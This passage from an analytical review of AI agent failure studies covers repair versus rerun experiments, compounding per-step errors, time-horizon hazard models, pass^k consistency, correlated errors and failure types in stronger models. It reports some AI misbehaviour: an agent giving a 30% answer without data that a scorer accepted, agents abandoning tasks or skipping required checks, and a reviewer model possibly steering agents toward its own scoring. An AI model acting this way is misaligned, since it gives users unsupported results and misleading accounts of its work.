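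These percentages do not separate model problems from harness problems, because METR's examples of easy fixes include further training of the model. Sorted by type, the same mistakes were most often bad reasoning (28%) or a bad plan (16%). Misinterpreting an observation, such as believing a script had worked when it had failed, made up 8%.

METR tested whether spurious mistakes were fixable on ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that nothing earlier in the run supported. The researchers rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake, and let the agent continue. They repeated the correction whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent kept repeating almost the same action until it ran out of tokens.

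In those three runs of a real agent, the premature conclusion masked the repetition by ending the run before the repetition could appear. If all 78 spurious failures behaved like these ten, correcting the marked mistake would have saved about 40% of them, or 20% of all the failures, far below the 51% one would estimate from the labels. Fixing the repetition as well might have saved more. With only ten runs, though, the true rescue rate for spurious failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

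METR's figure also lacks a control, so some of the four rescued runs might have succeeded on a second try without the correction. In Jin and colleagues' table, the richer harness rescued 9.4% of the procedural failures, but a plain rerun rescued the same share, so the harness showed no benefit beyond retrying for these failures.

### One targeted correction against plain reruns

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used such controls in *Repair or Resample?*. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and these make up the SymFail dataset. A tool called SymTrace records every reply from the model and the tools. To replay a run, it restarts the system and returns the recorded replies up to a chosen step, so that everything before that step stays the same. The agents then run live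 from that step.

The targeted correction doesn't use the correct answer or any human diagnosis. The system uses fixed rules to detect four kinds of symptom: breaking a stated constraint, repeating a failed action, continuing after an error, and claiming something that the results contradict. A language model then confirms or rejects each suspected symptom. At the first step that scores high enough, the system replays the run to that point and gives the agent the symptom and the evidence for it.

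| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted correction | 1 | 20.15% |
| Full rerun | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun, asked to reflect on its earlier answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun, with general criticism of its earlier answer | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Correction at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Correction at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

The targeted correction repaired 108 failures, and the plain reruns repaired 37. The targeted correction also did best in each of the three systems. Asking the agent to reflect on its earlier answer, or giving it general criticism, worked no better than a plain rerun. The closest control used random steps, since it also allowed one attempt from a fixed history, and the targeted correction beat it by about 16 points.

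The cause of the 16-point advantage is less clear. The targeted correction named the symptom and quoted the evidence, but at a random or final step the agent got only a general instruction to check its work. Luan and colleagues note that the advantage could come from intervening at the right step or from giving better advice. Testing specific advice at a random step, or general advice at the suspicious one, would separate these explanations.

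The plain reruns may also have been a weak baseline. If every unrepaired failure used its three attempts, there were at least 1,534 full reruns, but the logs record only 1,021 calls to the model, less than one per attempt. The targeted corrections made 1,328 calls in 536 attempts. Either some rerun calls were not logged, or many reruns hit a software error before they reached the model, and the study counts those reruns as failures. If every rerun had worked properly, reruns might have repaired more than 6.90% of the failures.

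A run can count as repaired even if the agent never obtained the data it needed. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents couldn't extract the weather records, and with two of the methods they concluded that they couldn't determine the rate. In the plain rerun, the agent answered 30%, admitting that it relied on general historical patterns. The scorer accepted that answer, so the run was counted as a repair.

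Luan and colleagues applied the correction only to runs they knew had failed, so the experiment measures the gain without subtracting any harm to successful runs. An operator who ran the detector on live traffic would also interrupt some runs that were going well, which could be harmful because the agents are so unstable. When the researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, with no correction, 39 of them failed in at least one repeat. The detector found a suspicious step in all 536 failures, but its value also depends on how often it finds one in a run that would have succeeded.

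Three annotators also independently marked the step where each of the 536 runs went wrong. All three chose the same step in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. Their kappa on the main category of symptom was 0.62. A fourth annotator made the final decision and could overrule them. In 100 cases, the final combination of labels and step matched none of the original three annotators' choices. Annotators therefore seem to agree more easily on where to intervene than on what went wrong.

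SymTrace used these human-chosen steps to test how repeatable the failures were. When the history up to the marked step was held constant, the same failure came back in 81% of replays, compared with 68% of full reruns. The difference is smaller than one might expect, partly because 71% of the failures went wrong so early that only two or three recorded events came before the marked step, so replaying or correcting a run from there is nearly the same as starting over.

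### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

A correction can also test whether a diagnosis was right. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a failed multi-agent run, split it into separate attempts at the task, and propose a faulty step in each. Their system then edited the plan or an instruction at that step and reran the agents from there. Success supports the diagnosis, while failure counts against it if the agents followed the edit faithfully.

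This turned 18% of Magentic-One's failures into successes on one set of web tasks and 28% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It did the same for 49% of AG2's failures on mathematics problems. These rates depend on the tasks and on how often the same runs would have succeeded without the edit, so they don't measure how many diagnoses were correct. The tests supported or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed diagnoses and left the rest undecided. That share is modest, but diagnoses based only on reading the record are not tested this way.

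Ma and colleagues also rechecked 29 of the cases in which Zhang, Yin and colleagues had asked people to mark the decisive step. They found the marked step uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In one run, the lead agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Either a better instruction or a browsing agent that reported the missing control might have prevented the wrong click.

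Ma and colleagues found that any of several corrections can repair the same failed run, so the shares of failed runs that each correction repairs could add up to more than 100%, as the shares for smoking and alcohol did.

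## Whether errors are independent within a run and across repeated runs

In the refund example, each kind of fault either occurred in a run or didn't. A real run has many steps, and the benefit of a better model depends on how errors at different steps are related. It also depends on whether an agent that fails a task would fail it again on the next attempt.

### A small gain at every step

In the simplest model, every step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, and one wrong step fails the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step run succeeds 36.6% of the time. Raising p by 0.9 points, to 99.9%, increases that to 90.5% and removes 85% of the failures.

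| Steps in the run | Failure rate at 99% per step | Failure rate at 99.9% per step | Avoidable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 85% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 37% |

The same improvement removes a smaller share of failures in very long runs because each of those runs contains several errors. If 99% of steps are correct, a 1,000-step run has ten errors on average, and eliminating 90% of errors would still leave an average of one per run.

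In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to calculate the task length at which the success rate falls to one half. This length is ln 0.5 / ln p, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Progress that looks slow on short tests can therefore be fast on long tasks. They note that the calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

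Allowing for recovery changes the formula. If the agent catches and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do harm, a run succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

If an agent gets 99% of steps right (p) and recovers from 90% of its errors (r), a 100-step run succeeds 90.5% of the time, the same as for an agent with 99.9% accuracy and no recovery. An operator can't tell from the success rate alone whether an agent seldom errs or errs ten times as often and repairs most of its errors. The operator might get the same gain from a better model or from a harness that reports errors clearly. The value of r varies with the type of error, and is probably close to zero for errors that produce no visible sign, which agents almost never recovered from in Jin and colleagues' richer harness.

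### A half-life for agents

METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of the per-step formula fitted METR's results on 170 software and reasoning tasks about as well as METR's own curve. His version assumes a constant chance of failure, or hazard, for each minute the task would take a human. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by one time horizon, so an agent with a one-hour time horizon would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

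If an agent's chance of failing is constant for each minute of a task (a constant hazard), the task length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50% success, and the length for 99% success about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths for 80% and 50% success were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People did better than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%.

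Other explanations fit the same data. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, instead of a count of steps. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an agent with time horizon h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h / (h + t). For a task twice as long as the horizon, this gives a success rate of 33%, compared with 25% under the half-life model. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, the rates are 9% and 0.1%. The two models imply different remedies, since success on a long task might require fewer mistakes per step or a more difficult insight.

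Human minutes are also a poor substitute for steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of 228 METR tasks was for 26 AI models. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, although they would be much harder if the risk of failure were constant per human minute.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a re-analysis that fitted a more flexible curve and found a declining hazard for every model, as if agents become less likely to fail in each further minute of a task. But mixing easy and hard tasks produces the same curve, a possibility Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and four hours on the others.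 It succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks and 38% of two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 55% at one hour would give 30% at two hours, so the hazard seems to fall when the tasks are pooled.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this problem is general. However accurate the measurements, the curves that Ord and others fitted can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs can help, because if the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long, even when tasks differ in difficulty. The length at which an agent succeeds four times out of four should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. An analysis that Zhao cites found that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. This suggests that failures increase more than proportionally with task length, which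 is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

Zhao's estimates point the same way but aren't conclusive. In METR's older data, the results for all five leading models ruled out a constant or declining hazard. In the newer data, the results for none of the ten leading models did once Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao concedes that the data can't verify the method's assumptions, and that the pattern could arise because a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. Settling the question would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

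### Errors that breed more errors

Sinha and colleagues varied the length of one very artificial task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to a set of five-letter words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers score each turn by whether the total changed by the right amount, so a mistake in one turn doesn't count against later turns.

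Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If per-turn accuracy were constant, it would have to be below about 96% from the start to produce that many failures. Instead, accuracy fell as the runs went on.

To find out why accuracy fell in later turns, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. This is direct evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, since the researchers changed the errors and kept the task the same. Larger models were no less susceptible to this effect.

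Models that reason before answering largely escaped the effect. GPT-5 with reasoning executed over 2,100 steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't complete four. This cascade is therefore a capability failure, and reasoning before answering, which was already common in 2025, removes it. The result may not extend to every kind of cascade, because in the adding task an error affects only what the model reads. A refund agent that pays the wrong customer also changes the shop's database, and better reasoning at the next step doesn't recover the money.

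### Drift from the usual path

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for cascades in the records of more realistic agents. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that use everyday and professional software. Each of 22 models attempted every task three times, making about 20 tool calls per run. For each task, Lee defined the canonical path as the list of tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the list.

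Lee then compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. Adherence was 0.06 higher in the successful runs. The difference was undetectable in the first half of each run, which suggests gradual drift rather than one early mistake. After a model called a tool that wasn't on the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%.

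Lee calls this a causal mechanism, but the evidence doesn't establish causation. An awkward part of the task could cause several unusual calls in a row without any of them causing the next. An agent that opens web pages with an unusual tool will also tend to use it more than once. Adherence at the end of a run also partly measures the outcome itself. In one of Lee's examples, the list consists of tools for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task finished. The failed run never wrote the file, so it was bound to score lower on adherence.

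The proposed remedy is also untested. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that the restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful runs do. An ordinary run succeeds about 49% of the time on these tasks, which a model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, so roughly half of the predicted gain could come from simply trying again.

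### Failing at random and failing the same tasks

Repeated runs also help separate failures of ability from failures of consistency. Researchers use pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench.

Suppose two refund agents each succeed in half of their runs. The first has a 50% chance of success on each task. The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the others.

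| | Fails at random | Always fails the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@3 | 87.5% | 50% |
| Pass^3 | 12.5% | 50% |

The first agent can do every task, but not reliably. The second lacks the capability to do the tasks it always fails, at least with its present tools and instructions. If an operator could recognise a correct result and safely repeat a failed attempt, allowing three tries would remove 75% of the first agent's failures and none of the second's. Refunds are hard to retry safely because a repeated attempt may pay the customer twice.

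This distinction doesn't fully match the earlier definition of capability failures. A better model might also avoid the first agent's failures by being more consistent. The second agent's failures might come from a missing tool or a faulty scorer, which no model could overcome. When an agent fails on every run, we know that retrying won't help, but not why it fails.

Real agents fall between these extremes. The last column of the next table, calculated from Lee's figures, gives the share of each model's failed runs that were on tasks the model solved at least once in three attempts.

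| Model on Toolathlon | Average success | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Failures on tasks it solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.5% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.9% | 33.0% | 5.7% | 17% |
| o3 | 18.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 4% |

If Claude Opus 4.5 had the same 43.5% chance on every task, its pass@3 would be 82% and its pass^3 would be 8%. The actual figures are closer to those of an agent that always fails the same tasks. METR's data show a similar pattern. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with the 60% or so expected if the runs were independent.

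Across all 22 models, about 15% of failed runs were on tasks that the same model solved at least once. The true share of intermittent failures is higher, because three attempts are too few to reveal many of them. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail all three attempts 73% of the time. Even so, the figure fits poorly with Lee's emphasis on reliability, because most of the failures look like the second refund agent's.

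Lee concludes that capability gains alone can't make agents reliable. The table only partly supports this. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every attempt at over half of the tasks within its reach, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on none, so the stronger model was more consistent. But intermittent failures made up a larger share of its remaining failures. As models improve, operators may see fewer tasks fail but find the remaining failures harder to predict.

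### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured four aspects of reliability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request.
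- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times, and the researchers also ran the tasks with five paraphrased instructions and with artificial tool faults. They averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but reported safety separately, since an average can obscure a rare, severe failure.

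Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose only slightly, and less than accuracy did. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Some parts of it improved more than others. Models became much better at matching their confidence to their success rate, and the newest ones broke fewer rules. But models remained inconsistent from run to run, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some still failed when the user worded the same request differently.

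Two equally accurate models can differ in reliability, as the two refund agents show. Rabanser and colleagues make this point in response to the objection that greater accuracy brings reliability with it. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. However, accuracy still affects the researchers' measurements, which they describe as independent of raw accuracy.

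The paper's formula for outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0. The lowest possible overall score therefore depends on the agent's average accuracy. It is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each task scores 0.64, even though its failures are as random as its accuracy allows. The paper describes the measure as normalised for accuracy, but the formula divides by the largest variance possible at any accuracy, rather than the largest possible at the agent's own accuracy.

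Changes in accuracy can bias the consistency trend in either direction. Even if failures stay random, accuracy gains raise the consistency score when accuracy is above 50% and lower it when accuracy is below 50%, because an agent that fails every task is also perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why small models look so consistent. A fairer comparison would divide each model's variation between runs by the maximum possible at its accuracy.

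The overall score also had limited room to rise, because most models were already near the maximum for tool faults and format changes, and an agent loses consistency points for reaching the right answer by a different route. The low consistency of outcomes is better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the small rise in the average.

### Errors that models share

A second model can check the first, but this works best if the two make different mistakes. Toolathlon suggests that models often fail on the same tasks. They succeeded in about 24% of all runs, so if every task had been equally hard, each would have had about 15 successes in its 65 or so runs. Yet 34 of the 108 tasks had fewer than three. Models that fail the same task don't necessarily make the same error, since they can fail a very hard or broken task in different ways.

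*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. The study mostly tested models on single questions, so the 60% figure may not apply to agents that act in many steps.

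Shared errors can greatly reduce the value of a check. Suppose the refund agent gets 100 of every 1,000 refunds wrong, and a second model approves or rejects each one before payment. If the second model misses 10% of the errors, 10 wrong refunds go through. If it misreads the same policy clause in the same way as the agent in half of those 100 cases, at least 50 go through. Replacing both models with more accurate ones would reduce the number of errors, but it might also increase the share of errors that both models make.

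Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than it appears. In Shi and colleagues' labelling study, Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned causes to failures that included its own. A model that misunderstands a task while doing it may misunderstand it again while reviewing the record. A check that works differently avoids some of these repeated errors. For example, a program that compares the refund with the amount in the order database doesn't interpret the customer's message, so it can't repeat the agent's misreading, but it also can't detect that the agent chose the wrong order.

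## Which failures shrink and which persist in stronger models

Another way to estimate which failures better models would remove is to give the same tasks to a weaker and a stronger model, label each model's failures, and compare them. In studies that do this, the stronger models make far fewer tool errors and rarely repeat an action that has failed. They improve less consistently at following required steps, asking before they act, and staying within their permissions.

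### Shares and counts

Many of these studies report only each type's share of failures, which can mislead. Suppose a weaker and a stronger refund agent handle the same 1,000 requests.

| First error in the run | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool call | 240 (60%) | 30 (20%) |
| Wrong inference from the customer's message | 160 (40%) | 120 (80%) |
| All failures | 400 | 150 |

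The number of wrong inferences falls by a quarter, but their share of all failures doubles, so a report on the stronger model could fairly call inference its main weakness. The number of failures of one type is total failures times that type's share, so it rises only if the share grows by a larger factor than the total shrinks.

Even the counts can understate progress. Without its 240 wrong tool calls, the weaker model would probably have gone on to make more wrong inferences in some of the same runs.

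### From GPT-4 to o1

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced time horizons in the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In the same paper, they hand-labelled 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before answering, giving each run one label.

| Failure type | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
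| Abandoning the task early, or submitting without checking | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
| Other | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |

The table covers only samples of failures, so it doesn't show how often either model failed. But o1 succeeded at more tasks overall, so if the samples are representative, repeated actions fell by at least 84%, the drop in their share of failures.

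Early abandonment is harder to interpret. Its share of failures nearly doubled, so it became rarer only if o1 failed at most about half as often as GPT-4. That seems unlikely, because the newest models in the study completed only about half of the tasks. GPT-4 would have had to fail nearly all of them, but it could do many of the short ones. Early abandonment probably didn't become rarer, and may have become more common. Kwa and colleagues suggest that o1's failures came from harder tasks, or that giving up early was a quirk of o1.

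METR also gave o1 a slightly different harness because the model seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, so some of the drop in repeated actions may be due to the harness. With about 30 runs per model, only the largest differences are meaningful.

The same paper has better evidence on messy tasks, which have unclear feedback, limited resources or other complications of real work. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 such factors. Each additional factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. On tasks that take people under an hour, success rose by about 40 points between early 2023 and 2025 on both the messier and the less messy half, though the messier tasks remained harder.

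Messy tasks can make up a growing share of failures even when agents improve by the same number of percentage points on messy and tidy tasks. If failure rates fell from 60% to 20% on tidy tasks and from 80% to 40% on an equal number of messy ones, the messy tasks' share of all failures would rise from 57% to 67%, even though agents failed them half as often as before.

### From tool errors to wrong inferences

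Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, found a similar shift in a simulated online computer-parts shop built by their company, Surge AI. They gave agents 150 customer-support tasks and sorted the failures into five levels: tool use, planning, adapting to surprises, sticking to the facts at hand, and common-sense reasoning. Weaker models mostly failed at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two.

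When asked for gold-tier customers with urgent tickets, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer ID. When asked who had ordered a recalled product, it entered the product's name instead of looking up the ID the tool required. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max planned correctly when a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", but the database spelled the brand as one word. Their searches returned nothing, and they told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched another way.

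GPT-5 failed at the highest level, on a task that required it to decide which tickets were returns. One customer wanted a refund for a purchase his son had made without permission, which he had noticed when "the package showed up". He had the goods, so the ticket was a return, but GPT-5 didn't flag it.

The best model, GPT-5.2, still failed about 40% of the tasks. Ritchie and colleagues note that weak models seldom got far enough for common sense to be the main obstacle, which is another case of masking. Nova 1 Pro would probably have misjudged the return too if it had found the ticket. A run needs working tool calls before it can fail on anything subtler, so this order of failures would appear even if models improved at all five skills at the same pace. The order therefore doesn't show that common sense is harder to improve than tool use.

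The levels also overlap. An agent that reads "the package showed up" and fails to conclude that the customer has the package has made an ordinary reasoning error, which a more capable model could well avoid.

### Calls that agents leave out

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 office and customer-service scenarios in three commercial harnesses. It concludes that weaker models choose the wrong tool or repeat calls, while stronger ones omit necessary calls, for example by creating an appointment without first checking for conflicts.

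The next table uses their published scores to give a rough count of errors per 100 scenarios in one harness, LlamaIndex, with each type's share of the errors in brackets. The count assumes that the failure labels apply to every scenario in which the agent's tool calls were wrong.

| Model | Wrong tool calls, all types | Left out a required call | Chose the wrong tool or repeated a call |
|---|---|---|---|
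| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.2 | 8.3 (46%) | 6.8 (38%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2 | 10.5 (52%) | 6.9 (34%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 22.2 | 12.7 (57%) | 7.6 (34%) |
| Qwen3-Max | 24.1 | 9.5 (40%) | 10.4 (43%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.0 | 13.9 (55%) | 8.8 (35%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.8 | 10.4 (39%) | 14.2 (53%) |

Wrong and repeated calls become rarer as models get stronger, with Claude making about half as many as DeepSeek. Omitted calls don't consistently become rarer. Compared with DeepSeek, Claude omits a fifth fewer calls, Gemini omits the same number, and GPT-5.2 Pro omits over a fifth more.

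GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit the paper's conclusion. It is one of the two weakest models, yet it leaves out calls as often as the strong ones. Its mix of errors is almost identical to that of GPT-5.2 Pro, another OpenAI model. How a developer trains its models may therefore affect the mix of failures as much as how capable the models are.

Omitted calls and early abandonment may persist because they produce no error message. Stronger models are better at responding to errors, which tools usually return when an agent sends a malformed request but not when it skips a check. Jin and colleagues' richer harness had the same limit and rescued few failures that produced no visible error.

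A harness can make an agent's silent omissions visible. Naik and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review each proposed call for bad values, skipped steps and needless repetition, and send objections back to the agent. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the review turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. That net gain of 28 puts the avoidable share of failures at about 19%. Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the scenarios and scored the results, so the review may have steered the agent towards actions that Sonnet 4.5 would score well.

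Written instructions to be careful did much less, raising DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points but changing the scores of Gemini, Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than half a point. The review raised DeepSeek's score by 7.7 points but GPT-5.2 Pro's by only 2.8, even though it checked for skipped calls, GPT-5.2 Pro's most common error.

### From always failing to sometimes failing

Ye and colleagues also ran three newer models on Claw-Eval's office tasks, again three times per task, and compared them with their predecessors.

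| Older → newer model | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved once or twice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.8 | 19.2% → 8.7% | 10.0% → 16.1% |
| GLM 5 Turbo → GLM 5.2 | 26.1% → 16.8% | 16.8% → 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.2% → 15.7% | 15.6% → 21.4% |

The number of tasks that a model never solved fell by between a third and just over half with each newer model. But the number it solved only some of the time rose, noticeably for Claude and GPT and by about one task for GLM. Of the tasks Claude failed at least once, the share it also solved at least once rose from about a third to two-thirds.

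This could happen without the newer models becoming less reliable at anything. A task that goes from no successes in three attempts to one or two moves from the middle column to the last. The published totals don't show how many tasks did this and how many fell from three successes to two, but the large drop in unsolved tasks suggests that most of the tasks that changed improved. Lee's comparison of different models on Toolathlon showed the same tendency, and here it appears between versions of the same model family. Retries can therefore probably fix a larger share of the newer models' failures than of the older models' failures.

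### More reasoning with the same model

A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways. Raising the reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, gives a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same.

On the same Claw-Eval tasks, Ye and colleagues found that the benefit of higher effort depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32.3% of tasks on all three attempts at low effort and 55.9% at high effort, which removed 35% of its shortfall. GPT-5.4 rose from 57.8% to 60.2%, which removed 6%. Gemini also made twice as many tool calls per run at high effort. Across all models, the most common failure on these tasks was acting without reading the supplied data, so some of Gemini's gain may have come from reading more of it.

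*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors more reasoning removes, using puzzles about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. In one puzzle, the model must find the smallest number of moves that brings a given number of tokens to one place. It can make bookkeeping errors (misreading a connection or moving tokens incorrectly) or search errors (overlooking a shorter route).

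As reasoning effort rose, errors of search, inference and counting fell in the paper's sample, while the number of bookkeeping errors stayed fairly stable. The paper suggests that extra reasoning mainly helps with the higher-level work. If so, better reasoning would do little to reduce bookkeeping errors, the lapses that most resemble misperception.

The sampling method weakens this conclusion. The sample included at most three wrong answers for each combination of model, effort level, difficulty, task and type of answer. On the hardest puzzles about counting reachable states, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 349 of 400 at medium effort and 55 at the highest, but the sample could include no more than three failures from each. If a quarter of the failures were bookkeeping errors at both settings, their number would have dropped from about 87 to 14, but the sample would be expected to contain the same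 number from each setting. The count in this sample could therefore stay stable even if the real number fell sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol also assigned the labels, including those for its own mistakes.

Koussios and colleagues also rewrote a quarter of the puzzles in a longer, more explicit format. Average accuracy across four models rose from about 44% to 50%, removing 11% of the failures. The gain was largest on the shortest-route puzzle, where bookkeeping errors dominate. The researchers think the explicit format helps the search, but it could equally reduce misreading by making the connections easier to read.

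These are puzzles with all the information in the prompt, so they leave out some sources of error that a deployed agent faces. But an agent that tracks stock, bookings or open refunds has to do much the same bookkeeping.

### Testing whether one error survives an upgrade

A broad label such as "reasoning" can hide an error that persists after an upgrade. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes errors more narrowly and tests whether they recur. Its system explains a failed run, then builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change everything else. If the refund agent does not send a confirmation after issuing a refund, the new tasks might involve an exchange or a change of address, which also end with a confirmation. The system counts the error as a behaviour of the agent if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three.

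Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness and produced 536 descriptions of recurring errors. In one, the agent keeps planning the call it needs but never makes it, so the run ends with nothing done. This error occurred in GLM-5, its successor GLM-5.2, and GPT-5.4-nano. In another, agents on Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max kept researching until the run ended and never wrote the file the user had asked for. Both errors resemble the early abandonment and omitted calls in the other studies.

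The planning error seen in GLM-5 still occurs in GLM-5.2, but it could have become ten times rarer. The description of the error is based on only five failures across three models, and the search can't give a failure rate because it starts from tasks the agent has already failed and looks for more failures.

Its tasks could be used to measure the avoidable share for one specific error, though, which none of the labelling studies provide. An operator could build 50 variants around an error that matters, run the old and new models on all of them, and compare how often each model makes the error.

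### Failing to ask

Some tasks can't be done properly without asking a question. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 database and coding tasks and removed, contradicted or made vague three to five necessary facts in each. In one task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how fast a quick one is. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who supplies a missing fact only when asked about that fact.

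The researchers also ran the tasks with all the facts supplied. The difference in results measures the effect of an oracle substitution for asking. The last column for each kind of task gives the avoidable share. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database: must ask | Database: told everything | Avoidable share | Code: must ask | Code: told everything | Avoidable share |
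|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.3% | 86.0% | 85% | 2.0% | 67.3% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.3% | 86.0% | 83% | 1.3% | 67.3% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% | 88.7% | 83% | 5.3% | 84.7% | 84% |
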